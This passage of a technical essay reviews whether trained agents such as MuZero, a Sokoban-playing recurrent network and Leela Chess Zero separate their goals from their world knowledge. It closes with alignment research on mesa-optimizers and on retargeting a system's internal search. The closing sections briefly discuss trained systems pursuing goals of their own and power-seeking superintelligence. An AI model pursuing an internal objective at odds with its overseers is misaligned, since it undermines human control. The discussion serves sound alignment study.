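The methods so far keep the objective out of the network or supply it as an input. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to influence where a network stores what it learns. Ordinarily, the training algorithm works backwards through the network to calculate how every weight should change to reduce the error on each example. These changes are called gradients. Gradient routing lets a designer choose which parts of the network each kind of example can change. The algorithm multiplies the gradients passing through each connection by a number, usually 1 to let them through or 0 to block them.

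For example, a designer could confine what the network learns from examples of visiting room A to one group of weights, and what it learns from examples of visiting room B to another. If this worked perfectly, deleting the first group would leave an agent that could still visit room B but not room A.

This would separate one goal from another, but not goals from knowledge, because the first group of weights would contain both the tendency to go to room A and the knowledge of how to get there. To separate those, the designer needs examples that teach one without the other. The designer could train one region to predict what happens next, using examples with no rewards, and use rewards to train only a different region. Assran and colleagues did something similar when they froze their encoder, since freezing has the same effect as blocking every gradient that would change it. The region trained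 on rewards could still learn facts about the world, though, if those facts help it earn more reward.

Blocking a gradient also doesn't stop information from flowing forwards through the network. A region that receives no updates from examples about room A still processes them, and other regions can use its output. If that region already represents the doors in a way that is useful for finding room A, the network may come to rely on it to do so. The designer controls which weights an example can change, but has to test the trained network, for instance by deleting a region, to find out what each region does.

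## MuZero, a planner whose model is shaped by its reward

MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind, plans with a learned model and has separate outputs, or heads, for expected reward, the value of a situation and the moves worth considering. Retraining only the reward head generally isn't enough to change its goal, because MuZero learns its model by predicting rewards, values and its own moves. The robot planner V-JEPA 2-AC, in contrast, learned its model without any goal.

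### How MuZero plans and learns

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build MuZero from three functions:

- The representation function $h$ converts the observations so far, such as recent frames of an Atari game, into a latent state.
- The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a possible action, and outputs the next latent state and the reward for that step.
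- The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and outputs a policy, which gives each action a probability, and a value.

If $k$ counts the steps that MuZero has imagined, then

$$s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad (r^k,s^k)=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad (p^k,v^k)=f(s^k)$$

The transition function and the reward function are separate components of a Markov decision process, but here a single network, $g$, outputs both.

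MuZero chooses each move by running simulations, 800 in board games and 50 in Atari, that together form a tree of imagined futures. Each simulation starts from the current situation and follows a path of imagined actions until it reaches one the search hasn't tried. The dynamics function then supplies a reward and a new latent state, and the prediction function supplies that state's value and policy. MuZero adds the rewards along the path to the discounted value at the end, and uses the total to update its average result $Q$ for every action on the path. After the simulations, it picks a real move, favouring the ones it simulated most often.

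Within a simulation, the search picks the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $P$ is the policy prior, the probability that the policy head gives an action, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried that action. MuZero rescales $Q$ to lie between 0 and 1. The factor $c$ starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of simulations. The first term favours actions that have gone well so far, and the second favours actions that have a high prior but that the search has rarely tried.

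To train the three functions, MuZero takes a recorded stretch of play, feeds the real actions into the dynamics function for $K=5$ steps, and compares its predictions with what happened. It adjusts all the weights $\theta$ together to reduce the loss

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k},r^k)+\ell^v(z_{t+k},v^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},p^k)\Big]+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the predicted reward with the actual reward $u$. The second compares the predicted value with $z$. In board games, $z$ is the final result, while in Atari it combines the next few rewards with the search's estimate of the rewards after that. The third compares the policy with $\pi$, the proportions in which the search tried each move. The last term keeps the weights small.

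This loss doesn't require the latent state to match the true state of the game or to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues see this as an advantage because the model doesn't have to keep track of irrelevant details, though which details are irrelevant depends on the reward. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

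### Why a new reward head isn't enough

Suppose MuZero has trained in the two-room world, and its policy head now gives "left" a probability of 99%. Room B's score rises from 0 to 2, and someone corrects the reward head so that it predicts 2 for going right. This helps only if the search simulates going right. An untried action starts with $Q=0$, while left has $Q=1$. After $n$ simulations of going left, the search tries right when

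$$0.01\,c\sqrt{n}\;>\;1+0.99\,c\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n}$$

which takes about 4,800 simulations. With equal priors for the two actions, it would take only four. At 50 or even 800 simulations per move, the search never sees the corrected reward. During training, MuZero adds random noise to the priors at the start of each search, which makes such blind spots less likely.

In Atari, the trained agent also played well with a single simulation per move, when the policy head alone selects the action. Replacing the reward head wouldn't change the agent's behaviour in this mode.

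The value head is also out of date, as stored values usually are after the reward changes. This matters whenever room B is beyond the search depth.

AlphaZero has this problem too, but its knowledge of the game is safer because the rules are in a perfect simulator, and its network predicts only the policy and the value. If AlphaZero were switched to a version of chess in which the checkmated player wins, the simulator would still move the pieces correctly, and only the score at the end would have to change. The policy and value heads would be wrong. Reversing the sign of the values wouldn't correct them, because the values predict who wins when both players are trying to give checkmate. But AlphaZero could learn a new policy and new values by playing against itself in the same simulator.

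MuZero's knowledge of the rules is harder to preserve, partly because some of it is in the policy head. MuZero gets a list of legal moves only for the current position, not for the positions it simulates during search. Illegal moves never occur in its training games, so the policy head learns to give them low probability in simulated positions. Erasing the policy head to remove the agent's old preferences would also erase this knowledge.

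### Value equivalence

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise account of what a model like MuZero's needs to get right. The Bellman update of a function $v$ under a policy $\pi$ is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with $V^\pi$ replaced by $v$, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, if they give the same Bellman update for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal V$, even if they differ in every other respect.

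A later version, from Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, needs only a set of policies. A model is properly value equivalent to the environment if each of those policies has the same value in both:

$$\tilde v_\pi(s)=v_\pi(s)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every } \pi \text{ in } \Pi$$

For example, two buildings might each have a left-hand door that leads to room A, which scores 1, and differ only in where the right-hand door leads.

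| | First building | Second building |
|---|---|---|
| Room behind the right-hand door | B | C |
| Value of going right when B and C both score 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of going right when B scores 2 and C scores 0 | 2 | 0 |

Under the first set of scores, every policy has the same value in both buildings, so an agent in the first building could plan just as well with a model of the second. Once room B scores 2, the buildings are no longer equivalent. An agent with the wrong model would keep going left, even if it had the correct score for every room.

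In a grid world where moving diagonally is impossible, Grimm and colleagues found a value-equivalent model that was full of diagonal moves but still gave every policy its correct value. They also proved that if a feature of the environment, such as the background of an image, has no effect on values, a properly value-equivalent model can have that feature change in any way. A new reward might depend on that feature.

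Requiring equivalence for more policies and functions rules out more models. The 2020 paper by Grimm and colleagues implies that, in a world with 20 states, 5 actions and known rewards, 5 sufficiently different policies and 20 sufficiently different functions are enough to rule out every model except the one with the true transition probabilities. This suggests that training a model on enough different rewards could make its objective replaceable, because the model would have to represent the world accurately.

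The guarantee that planning with the model will find the best policy requires proper value equivalence for every deterministic policy, and MuZero is far from meeting this requirement. The 2021 paper shows that a simplified version of MuZero's loss limits the model's error in the sense of proper value equivalence, but only for one reward and one policy, the agent's current one. When Grimm and colleagues also trained MuZero's model on the values of the agent's earlier policies, its median score across the Atari games improved slightly.

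Losses like MuZero's can also go wrong without any change of reward. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, study models that predict several possible outcomes and sample from them. Suppose a door leads to a room worth 1 in 70% of cases and to a room worth 0 otherwise, and the model gives the first room a probability of $q$. If training compares the value of a sampled prediction with the value of what really happened, the average squared error is

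$$0.3\,q+0.7\,(1-q)=0.7-0.4\,q$$

The correct model, with $q=0.7$, has an error of 0.42, while a model that always predicts the better room has an error of 0.3. Training favours the second model because the loss penalises variation in the model's own predictions. Voelcker and colleagues correct for this by estimating that variation from two or more samples and subtracting it.

The original MuZero avoids the problem because its model is deterministic. It can output a single latent state worth 0.7. Voelcker and colleagues prove that deterministic models can suffice to predict values one step ahead, even in a random environment. But that latent state doesn't have to record that there are two possible rooms, and the agent would need that information if someone changed the rooms' scores.

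### Where MuZero's model is accurate

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how close training gets to the goal the theory describes. They trained agents from different random starting points on three tasks with no randomness in the environment: 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the real environment gave.

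The predictions for the agent's own behaviour were almost perfect over short sequences, but the errors grew steadily as the sequences approached the training lengths (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). So the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data.

The models were less accurate for other behaviour. He and colleagues listed every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three tasks, the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. The researchers also saved each agent at several points in training and used its model from one point to evaluate its policy from another. Models were most accurate for policies from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large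 errors about the better policies that the agent learned later, so planning with an early model might not reveal that those policies were better. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

The last experiment tested planning. To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues removed the value head from the search and estimated the value of each new state by simulating random actions in the model. They ran one version of this search with the policy prior and another with equal probabilities for all actions, and repeated both with a perfect model of the environment.

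| Task | Learned model, without the prior | Learned model, with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some extent, but much worse than a perfect model | Better than the policy head alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the policy head alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the policy head alone |

The prior therefore saves time and also keeps the search close to the agent's usual behaviour, where the model is most accurate. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that the model made smaller errors on paths searched with the prior than on those searched without it. The failure in Breakout is weaker evidence against the model than the one in Lunar Lander, because removing the prior in Breakout didn't clearly hurt planning with the learned model more than planning with the perfect one.

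These results suggest that MuZero might adapt poorly to a new reward, even with a perfect reward head. A new reward often calls for behaviour unlike the agent's own, and the model is least accurate for such behaviour. The policy prior, which normally keeps the search away from actions the model predicts poorly, would also steer it back towards the old behaviour.

But the study changed the policies and not the reward, so it doesn't measure how well MuZero adapts to a new reward. If the new reward is similar to the old, the best behaviour may hardly change, and the model may be accurate enough. The errors are in predicted reward, so they could come from a model that no longer tracks the world accurately, or from one that does but predicts the wrong reward in unfamiliar situations. The second fault would be much easier to repair. He and colleagues also warn that their conclusions may not apply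 to versions of MuZero with additional training objectives.

There is some evidence that MuZero's model does lose information about the world. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, trained a separate network to reconstruct the screen from MuZero's latent states, without letting this training affect the latent states. In the maze game Chaser, the latent state for the current frame contained the precise position of the player's character, but the latent states that the model predicted for later frames did not. A version of MuZero also trained to reconstruct the screen could predict the position several steps ahead.

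### Changing the reward

The most direct test resembles Adams and Dickinson's experiment with rats. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) uses a world with two places where an episode can end. The first gives a reward of 4 and the second a reward of 2, so the agent learns to head for the first from almost everywhere. The researchers then cut the first reward to 1 and restart the agent very close to it, in an area it can't leave. The agent can discover the lower reward there but gets no new experience of the rest of the world. Finally, they place it between the two endings, where an ideal planner would head straight for the second.

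The researchers count how much further training an agent needs before it does this reliably, in steps weighted by how often it still fails. In a small grid world, a planner with a table of transitions and rewards scored a perfect 0. They tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which a cart with a weak engine has to climb a hill. Its best score was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for the model-free method Sarsa(λ). With other settings, MuZero scored as high as 6,120. The best version of MuZero would have scored 15,210 without the earlier training, so it reused much of what it had learned. But it still needed retraining for a change that an ideal planner handles immediately. The test used one simple task and another developer's implementation of MuZero, so the exact numbers may not carry over elsewhere.

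van Seijen and colleagues suspect that the parts of MuZero that depend on its current policy are to blame. In the grid world, they compared models that predict different numbers of steps ahead. A one-step model scored 1,680, a two-step model 24,870 and a five-step model 34,770. Like the successor representation, a model that predicts several steps ahead from only the first action has the old behaviour built in. MuZero's dynamics function avoids this because it receives every action separately, but its value head doesn't.

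A correct model also isn't enough for an agent to adapt if the agent doesn't use it to update its values everywhere. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) compared two agents with the same kind of one-step model. One used the model to update the value of a randomly chosen state at each step, and it adapted. The other updated only the state it was in. It was confined to the area around the reduced reward, so its values everywhere else stayed out of date and it failed to adapt. Wan and colleagues think this partly explains MuZero's result, because MuZero updates its value head only on states it has visited.

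Agents that learn to reconstruct their observations can also adapt poorly when the reward changes. Dreamer, a family of agents that train their policies on imagined experience, uses reconstruction, which gives an agent a reason to keep details that its current reward makes irrelevant. If rooms B and C look different, a Dreamer agent has a reason to represent them differently even when both score 0. But when Wan and colleagues tested DreamerV2 on a task where a jointed arm reaches for one of two targets, it adapted poorly to a local change of reward. So did PlaNet, a related agent that plans without relying on a value function, so outdated values can't be the whole explanation. They built a simple linear agent that adapted well, but couldn't get the same result with a version that used neural networks.

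Reconstruction hasn't improved MuZero's planning much either. When *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) added it to MuZero's training, the model became slightly more accurate, but the agent's behaviour didn't change in any important way.

Anand and colleagues tested reconstruction by training agents on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and then giving them five new ones. The Q-learning agent in this comparison uses the same network architecture as MuZero but doesn't plan.

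| Success rate | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| New tasks, with no further training | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| New tasks, after further training | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |

Planning helped on the new tasks. Reconstruction didn't help before further training, and it didn't make the agents learn faster during that training. The drop from 97.6% to 26.5% is weaker evidence against a replaceable objective than it looks, because the agent wasn't told what the new task was and had only the last 15 frames to infer it from. V-JEPA 2-AC wouldn't do well without a goal image either. The new tasks also involved objects the agent had never seen, so its knowledge of the world was incomplete for reasons unrelated to the reward.

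Anand and colleagues offer several explanations. The training data mostly covered what mattered for the first ten tasks, and the model may have given too much weight to features useful for them. The main difficulty may also be exploration, since even an agent that already understands how the world works still has to discover what the new reward is.

*Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (Walker, Vértes et al., 2023) removed the first set of tasks. Its version of MuZero trained first on curiosity, earning reward for reaching observations it couldn't yet predict well. It also learned to predict its own future latent states, so reward wasn't the only influence on its model. It then continued training on real tasks. This is easier than planning for a new reward without further training, but harder in one respect than an earlier method by Sekar and colleagues,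 which assumes that someone can label the agent's past experience with the new reward.

RoboDesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk, provided the cleanest comparison because only the reward changed between the two phases. The curious agent learned the nine new tasks in fewer steps than an agent starting from scratch, especially the harder ones, but its final performance was no better. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, it earned a reward of 12.7 after a million steps of training on the real tasks, compared with 8.5 for an agent starting from scratch. In Meta-World, where the objects changed too, it had only a small advantage, which disappeared after about 20 million frames.

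In Crafter, Walker and colleagues also reset some parts of the agent before the second phase to test which were worth keeping. Keeping the dynamics function helped, as one would expect if it contained knowledge of the world. Keeping the reward and value heads attached to the current state made no difference, which makes sense because they had learned to predict curiosity rewards. Keeping the policy head helped a great deal, even though the agent had learned that policy to satisfy its curiosity, so the head that most directly expressed the old objective also contained skills useful for the new one.

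## Planning found inside a model-free Sokoban network

Unlike MuZero, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) was designed without a model or a search procedure. It still learned to plan when its designers trained it to play the puzzle game *Sokoban* by rewarding good moves. Researchers have since worked out much of how it plans, so we can ask whether each part of the network holds knowledge, an objective or both.

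### A network without a planner

In *Sokoban*, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and an 8-by-8 playing area. An agent earns 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for pushing one off and earns 10 for finishing the level. It also loses 0.01 per step in the original experiments and 0.1 in some later ones.

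Guez, Mirza and colleagues built the DRC from standard neural network components in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). The main version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a "tick". Each layer's memory has 32 channels, each a grid with one number for every square on the board. To update the number at a square, the network combines the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using a small table of weights called a kernel. It uses the same kernel everywhere on the board. Detailed information moves only one square per update. After the last tick, the network outputs a move and an estimate of future reward.

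Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. The DRC solved 99% of *Sokoban* levels it had never seen, while I2A, an agent with an explicit learned model, solved 84%. The DRC trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the researchers gave it extra time by holding it still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network didn't improve.

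The agent learned to give itself extra time to compute. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, mostly in the first few steps of a level, although every step costs reward. Holding it still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles. When they retrained the network with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty than moving, standing still replaced many of the circles. The extra time mainly prevents greedy mistakes. On levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

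### Reading and editing the plan

All this behaviour could conceivably come from many rules of thumb. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for plans inside the network. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. An agent can do all three without an explicit world model.

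Researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never". The simplest probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, yet they did far better than probes that used the raw board. Adding the numbers from neighbouring squares hardly helped. The network therefore seems to store each piece of the plan at the square it concerns.

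If we draw the predictions as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow gradually, some forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at a time. In some levels the network begins with an obvious route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. These replacements are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but they are examples rather than measurements. Bush and colleagues did measure how plans improve with time. When they held the agent still for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks, the arrows better predicted what it later did.

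Bush and colleagues tested whether the plan influences the agent's moves by editing it. A probe associates each answer, such as "up" or "never", with a pattern of activations, and adding that pattern at a square writes the answer into the plan. They made 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, then wrote "never" along the short path and put an arrow at the start of the long one. The agent took the long path and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. In 200 levels with two routes for a box, the edits worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random patterns of similar size worked in 4% to 34%.

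In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, using difficult standard levels instead of specially made ones. Their edits sent a box in the chosen direction 49% of the time. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have left the box stuck. When the researchers tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate rose to 82.5%. After they stopped editing, the network usually made a better plan and followed it. The edits therefore changed the agent's route but not its goal of getting the boxes onto the targets.

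### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) showed that the plan is visible without probes. Many channels each correspond to a direction. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into groups. They also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move and measured how often this worked.

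| Channels | What they represent | Number | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Where boxes will go | 20 | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | Where the agent will go | 10 | 53.2% |
| Combined paths | Movement in several directions | 29 | Not given |
| Next move, at the agent's square | The next move | 4 | 98.9% |
| Next move, copied to every square | The next move | 4 | 99.7% |
| Objects | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 | Not given |
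| Unlabelled | No clear meaning | 21 | Not given |

The next-move channels score highest partly because they come just before the output. Agent-movement channels score lower because they affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

The first three groups contain the 59 path channels. Some cover roughly the next ten steps, and others, the long-term channels, cover steps further ahead. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over.

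To test whether these channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased their memory at each step and let the network recalculate them from the current board. This reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. The other channels may still be important. The targets are always visible, so the network can locate them again at every step, but a half-finished plan is much harder to reconstruct.

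The network builds a plan by extending paths, cutting off those that fail and choosing between those that remain. We can see how this works in a single row of squares, numbered from left to right. Let $r(x)$ be the activation of a "push right" channel at square $x$, and let $d(x)$ be the activation of a "push down" channel there. If we leave out turns and many details of the network, each update is roughly

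$$r_{\text{new}}(x)=f\big(s\,r(x)+a\,r(x-1)+b\,r(x+1)+e(x)-c\,d(x)\big)$$

where $s$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive weights and $f$ keeps the result between −1 and 1.

The term $e(x)$ comes from the board. It is positive near boxes and targets, where paths start, and negative where paths should stop, such as at walls.

The terms with $a$ and $b$ extend the path, and Taufeeque and colleagues call the weights behind them plan-extension kernels. If the agent is going to push a box right from square 3, the box will arrive at square 4, so the forward term adds "push right" at square 4. If the plan includes a push right from square 6, the box must first get there, perhaps by a push right from square 5, so the backward term adds "push right" at square 5. Suppose a box is on square 1 and a target is on square 7, six pushes to the right. The path starts with arrows at squares 1 and 6. One update adds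 squares 2 and 5, and the next adds 3 and 4, completing the path. Other kernels let a path turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so paths continue straight where possible.

The same kernels remove bad paths. When a path reaches a wall, the negative number there spreads back along the path, weakening it square by square until another route can replace it. In one test level, a path growing back from the target ran up a passage, turned and hit a wall. The negative signal spread back to the last junction, and the network found the correct route from there. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the number at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at places where a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative number. It stopped the weakening in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones,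 where negative numbers also have other uses.

The last term makes directions compete. If "push down" is strong at a square, it suppresses "push right" there, and vice versa, so a small lead quickly grows until only one direction remains. Taufeeque and colleagues call this winner-takes-all. When they removed the connections between two competing directions in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

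Understanding these mechanisms also allowed the researchers to improve the network. On boards much larger than those it was trained on, paths faded before they could meet. Multiplying the weights that maintain the paths by 1.2 let the agent solve one level enlarged to 40 by 40 squares. Training four other networks separately produced similar path channels and plan-extension kernels, and mostly the same kind of competition.

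### Knowledge, objective or both?

The target channels encode only where the targets are, which is a fact about the board, like the positions of the walls. These positions become goals because the network starts paths at targets and lets paths end there. That part of the objective is in the connections from the board to the path channels, and it is fairly separate from the knowledge of how boxes move. The network takes the target positions from each new level, much as V-JEPA 2-AC takes its goal from a picture, but the rule that boxes belong on targets stays fixed.

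The plan-extension kernels contain part of a transition model, since they encode where a box goes when the agent pushes it. A related kernel copies "push down" from a box's square to the square above, where the agent has to stand. Researchers found this knowledge in the weights, whereas the theorem that capable policies encode world models shows only that someone could recover such knowledge from behaviour.

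But these kernels also affect which routes the agent prefers. The network usually chooses short routes because it finishes planning them sooner. In the simplified row, a six-push path needs two updates and a ten-push path needs four. By the time the longer path is complete, the shorter one has usually suppressed it. The activations along a path don't fall as the path gets longer, even though training penalised every step.

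Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They started the network with both routes partly complete in its memory. The network chose the longer route when each had two squares missing, but chose the shorter one when the longer route had three missing and the shorter had two. The result comes from a single level, but the test is a good one because it separates a path's length from the time needed to complete it in memory. Normally, longer paths also take longer to complete.

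The network's preference for short paths would be hard to replace. If someone wanted the agent to take longer routes, there would be no penalty inside it to reverse. They could slow down the kernels, but that would also damage the network's ability to work out where boxes can go. The preference also depends partly on the architecture, because kernels that reach only one square at a time favour short paths whatever the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network estimates future reward by counting the active squares in its path channels. If so, the step penalty may be recoverable from that estimate, but the network doesn't use the estimate to choose its moves.

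The negative numbers at walls also combine two roles. They mark moves as impossible, which we know because the network planned a route through a wall when the researchers changed the number there. They also make every path that leads there rank lower, as a penalty would. We couldn't tell from the number alone whether the agent treats a square as solid or just as a bad place to push a box.

Winner-takes-all seems to encode very little about the world. It is a rule for choosing, with some arbitrary biases. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied most closely, "down" reinforces itself more than "right" does, so the network breaks ties in favour of down, even though the reward gives no reason to.

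The path activations don't fit neatly on either side of the Humean division between beliefs and desires, because they both predict where a box will go and help send it there. In a person, we would probably call this an intention. A Humean can accept intentions as products of beliefs and desires, and parts of this network do look like sources of each. But the network's preference for short routes has no source separate from its knowledge of how to extend routes.

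### Has the network learned to optimise?

Taufeeque and colleagues claim that the DRC settles whether agents can be mesa-optimizers, a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for trained systems that pursue goals of their own through internal reasoning. As evidence, they cite the network's planning process and its path activations, which they interpret as a learned value function. They say this function differs harmlessly from the training reward because it ignores path length.

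The evidence for planning is very good. Researchers found the plan inside the network, showed that changing it changes the agent's moves, and traced the weights that extend, prune and select paths. The evidence for an internal objective is weaker. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't do this, partly because they couldn't find a value for each plan inside the network. The 2025 results reduce some of that doubt by showing that two routes for the same box can be active at once and compete. But the winner depends on which route is finished first, how straight it is and which directions have an advantage, so the network may never calculate a separate score for how good each plan is.

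I think the claim is right if a mesa-optimizer only has to build and revise plans that reliably lead to some result. It remains unproven if a mesa-optimizer must also represent its objective explicitly and score plans against it. The path activations resemble action values in that they pass positive and negative information along a route and influence what the agent does. But Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that the activations don't behave like discounted or penalised reward.

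The explanation covers how the network finds a route for a box, but not what makes it switch from one box to another, which it sometimes does halfway through a route to save walking. Small changes, such as moving the agent by one square, can also change which plan it follows for no apparent reason. Finishing a level earns far more reward than placing any one box, and the order of the pushes can determine whether the level is solvable. Whatever makes the network pursue the whole level may therefore lie in the part that is still unexplained. The experiments also don't show whether someone could redirect the planner to a new goal, which is known as retargeting the search.

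### Look-ahead in chess networks

Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with tree search, provides similar but less complete evidence. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. They gave it difficult puzzles and replaced its activations at one square with those from a slightly altered position. This had an unusually large effect at the square where the player's second move, after the opponent's reply, would land. Replacing that square's activations in one of the later layers typically had an effect like reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. A probe could also predict the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of an untrained network.

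This is less surprising than planning in the DRC, because Leela's network learned from the results of tree searches by an earlier version, so it was in effect trained to imitate a planner. Jenner and colleagues also studied only one line of play at a time, so they didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that it does. In positions with two good lines, disrupting a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other. Cruz also found weaker traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, but couldn't tell whether the network was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

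Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move either. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move each would produce. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead mechanism worked normally in these puzzles, but the last layers tended to favour safer moves, and most of the correct moves involved a sacrifice. When the researchers edited the activations to reduce this bias, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

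Leela's training objective did not reward safety over winning. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates the network's training targets on the same puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of the weight. The network probably learned to play cautiously because caution works in ordinary games. Its estimate of who will win also favoured the correct move over the chosen one in 97% of the puzzles. Someone who inferred the network's goal from that estimate would therefore have predicted the wrong move in those puzzles.

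## Attempts to change a trained agent's goal from the inside

Researchers can edit the plans inside the *Sokoban* network to send a box along a different route, but the network still pushes its boxes onto the targets. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes a more ambitious edit, which he calls retargeting the search. If a trained system contains a planner, people could change the planner's goal without changing how it plans.

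### Wentworth's proposal

Wentworth assumes that training gives a system a general-purpose search process, meaning a planner that accepts many different goals. He also assumes that the system develops an internal concept of something people would want it to pursue, such as what its user intends. The second assumption relies on some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different minds in the same environment tend to arrive at much the same concepts.

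If both assumptions hold, someone with good enough tools for reading networks could take three steps:

1. Find the internal concept that corresponds to the desired goal.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it plans for that concept.

Alignment researchers often distinguish choosing the right objective (outer alignment) from getting a trained system to pursue it (inner alignment). Retargeting would solve the inner problem by writing the objective in directly, but choosing the right objective would be as hard as before. A slightly wrong target could be disastrous in a superintelligence, so Wentworth wouldn't trust the method with one. He also expects people would have to retarget a system repeatedly during training, so that it never becomes capable while pursuing a different objective.

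Wentworth argues that if either assumption fails, many other alignment schemes will be in trouble too, and that a system without a retargetable search may not be very dangerous. The second claim is doubtful, given Carlsmith's point that humans are messy too and can still seek power.

### Why training might produce a general planner

In a follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. The process doesn't have to generate complete plans and test them one by one. For example, someone planning a trip to the shops might look for a gap in their calendar, because time is scarce, and then pick a shop near wherever they will be, without ever listing possible trips.

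One reason to expect such a process is that training tends to find compact solutions. If a solution needs only some of a network's weights, the others can take any value, so training has more ways to find it. An agent that faces varied problems can save space by using one general planner instead of storing a method for each. Wentworth takes this argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), the original paper on mesa-optimizers.

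His other main reason is that planners break problems into smaller ones. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner might first look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento or San Francisco. Each of these subproblems has its own destination, so a planner that can accept a new destination can call itself to solve each one. Even an agent with only one final goal would therefore benefit from a planner with a replaceable goal.

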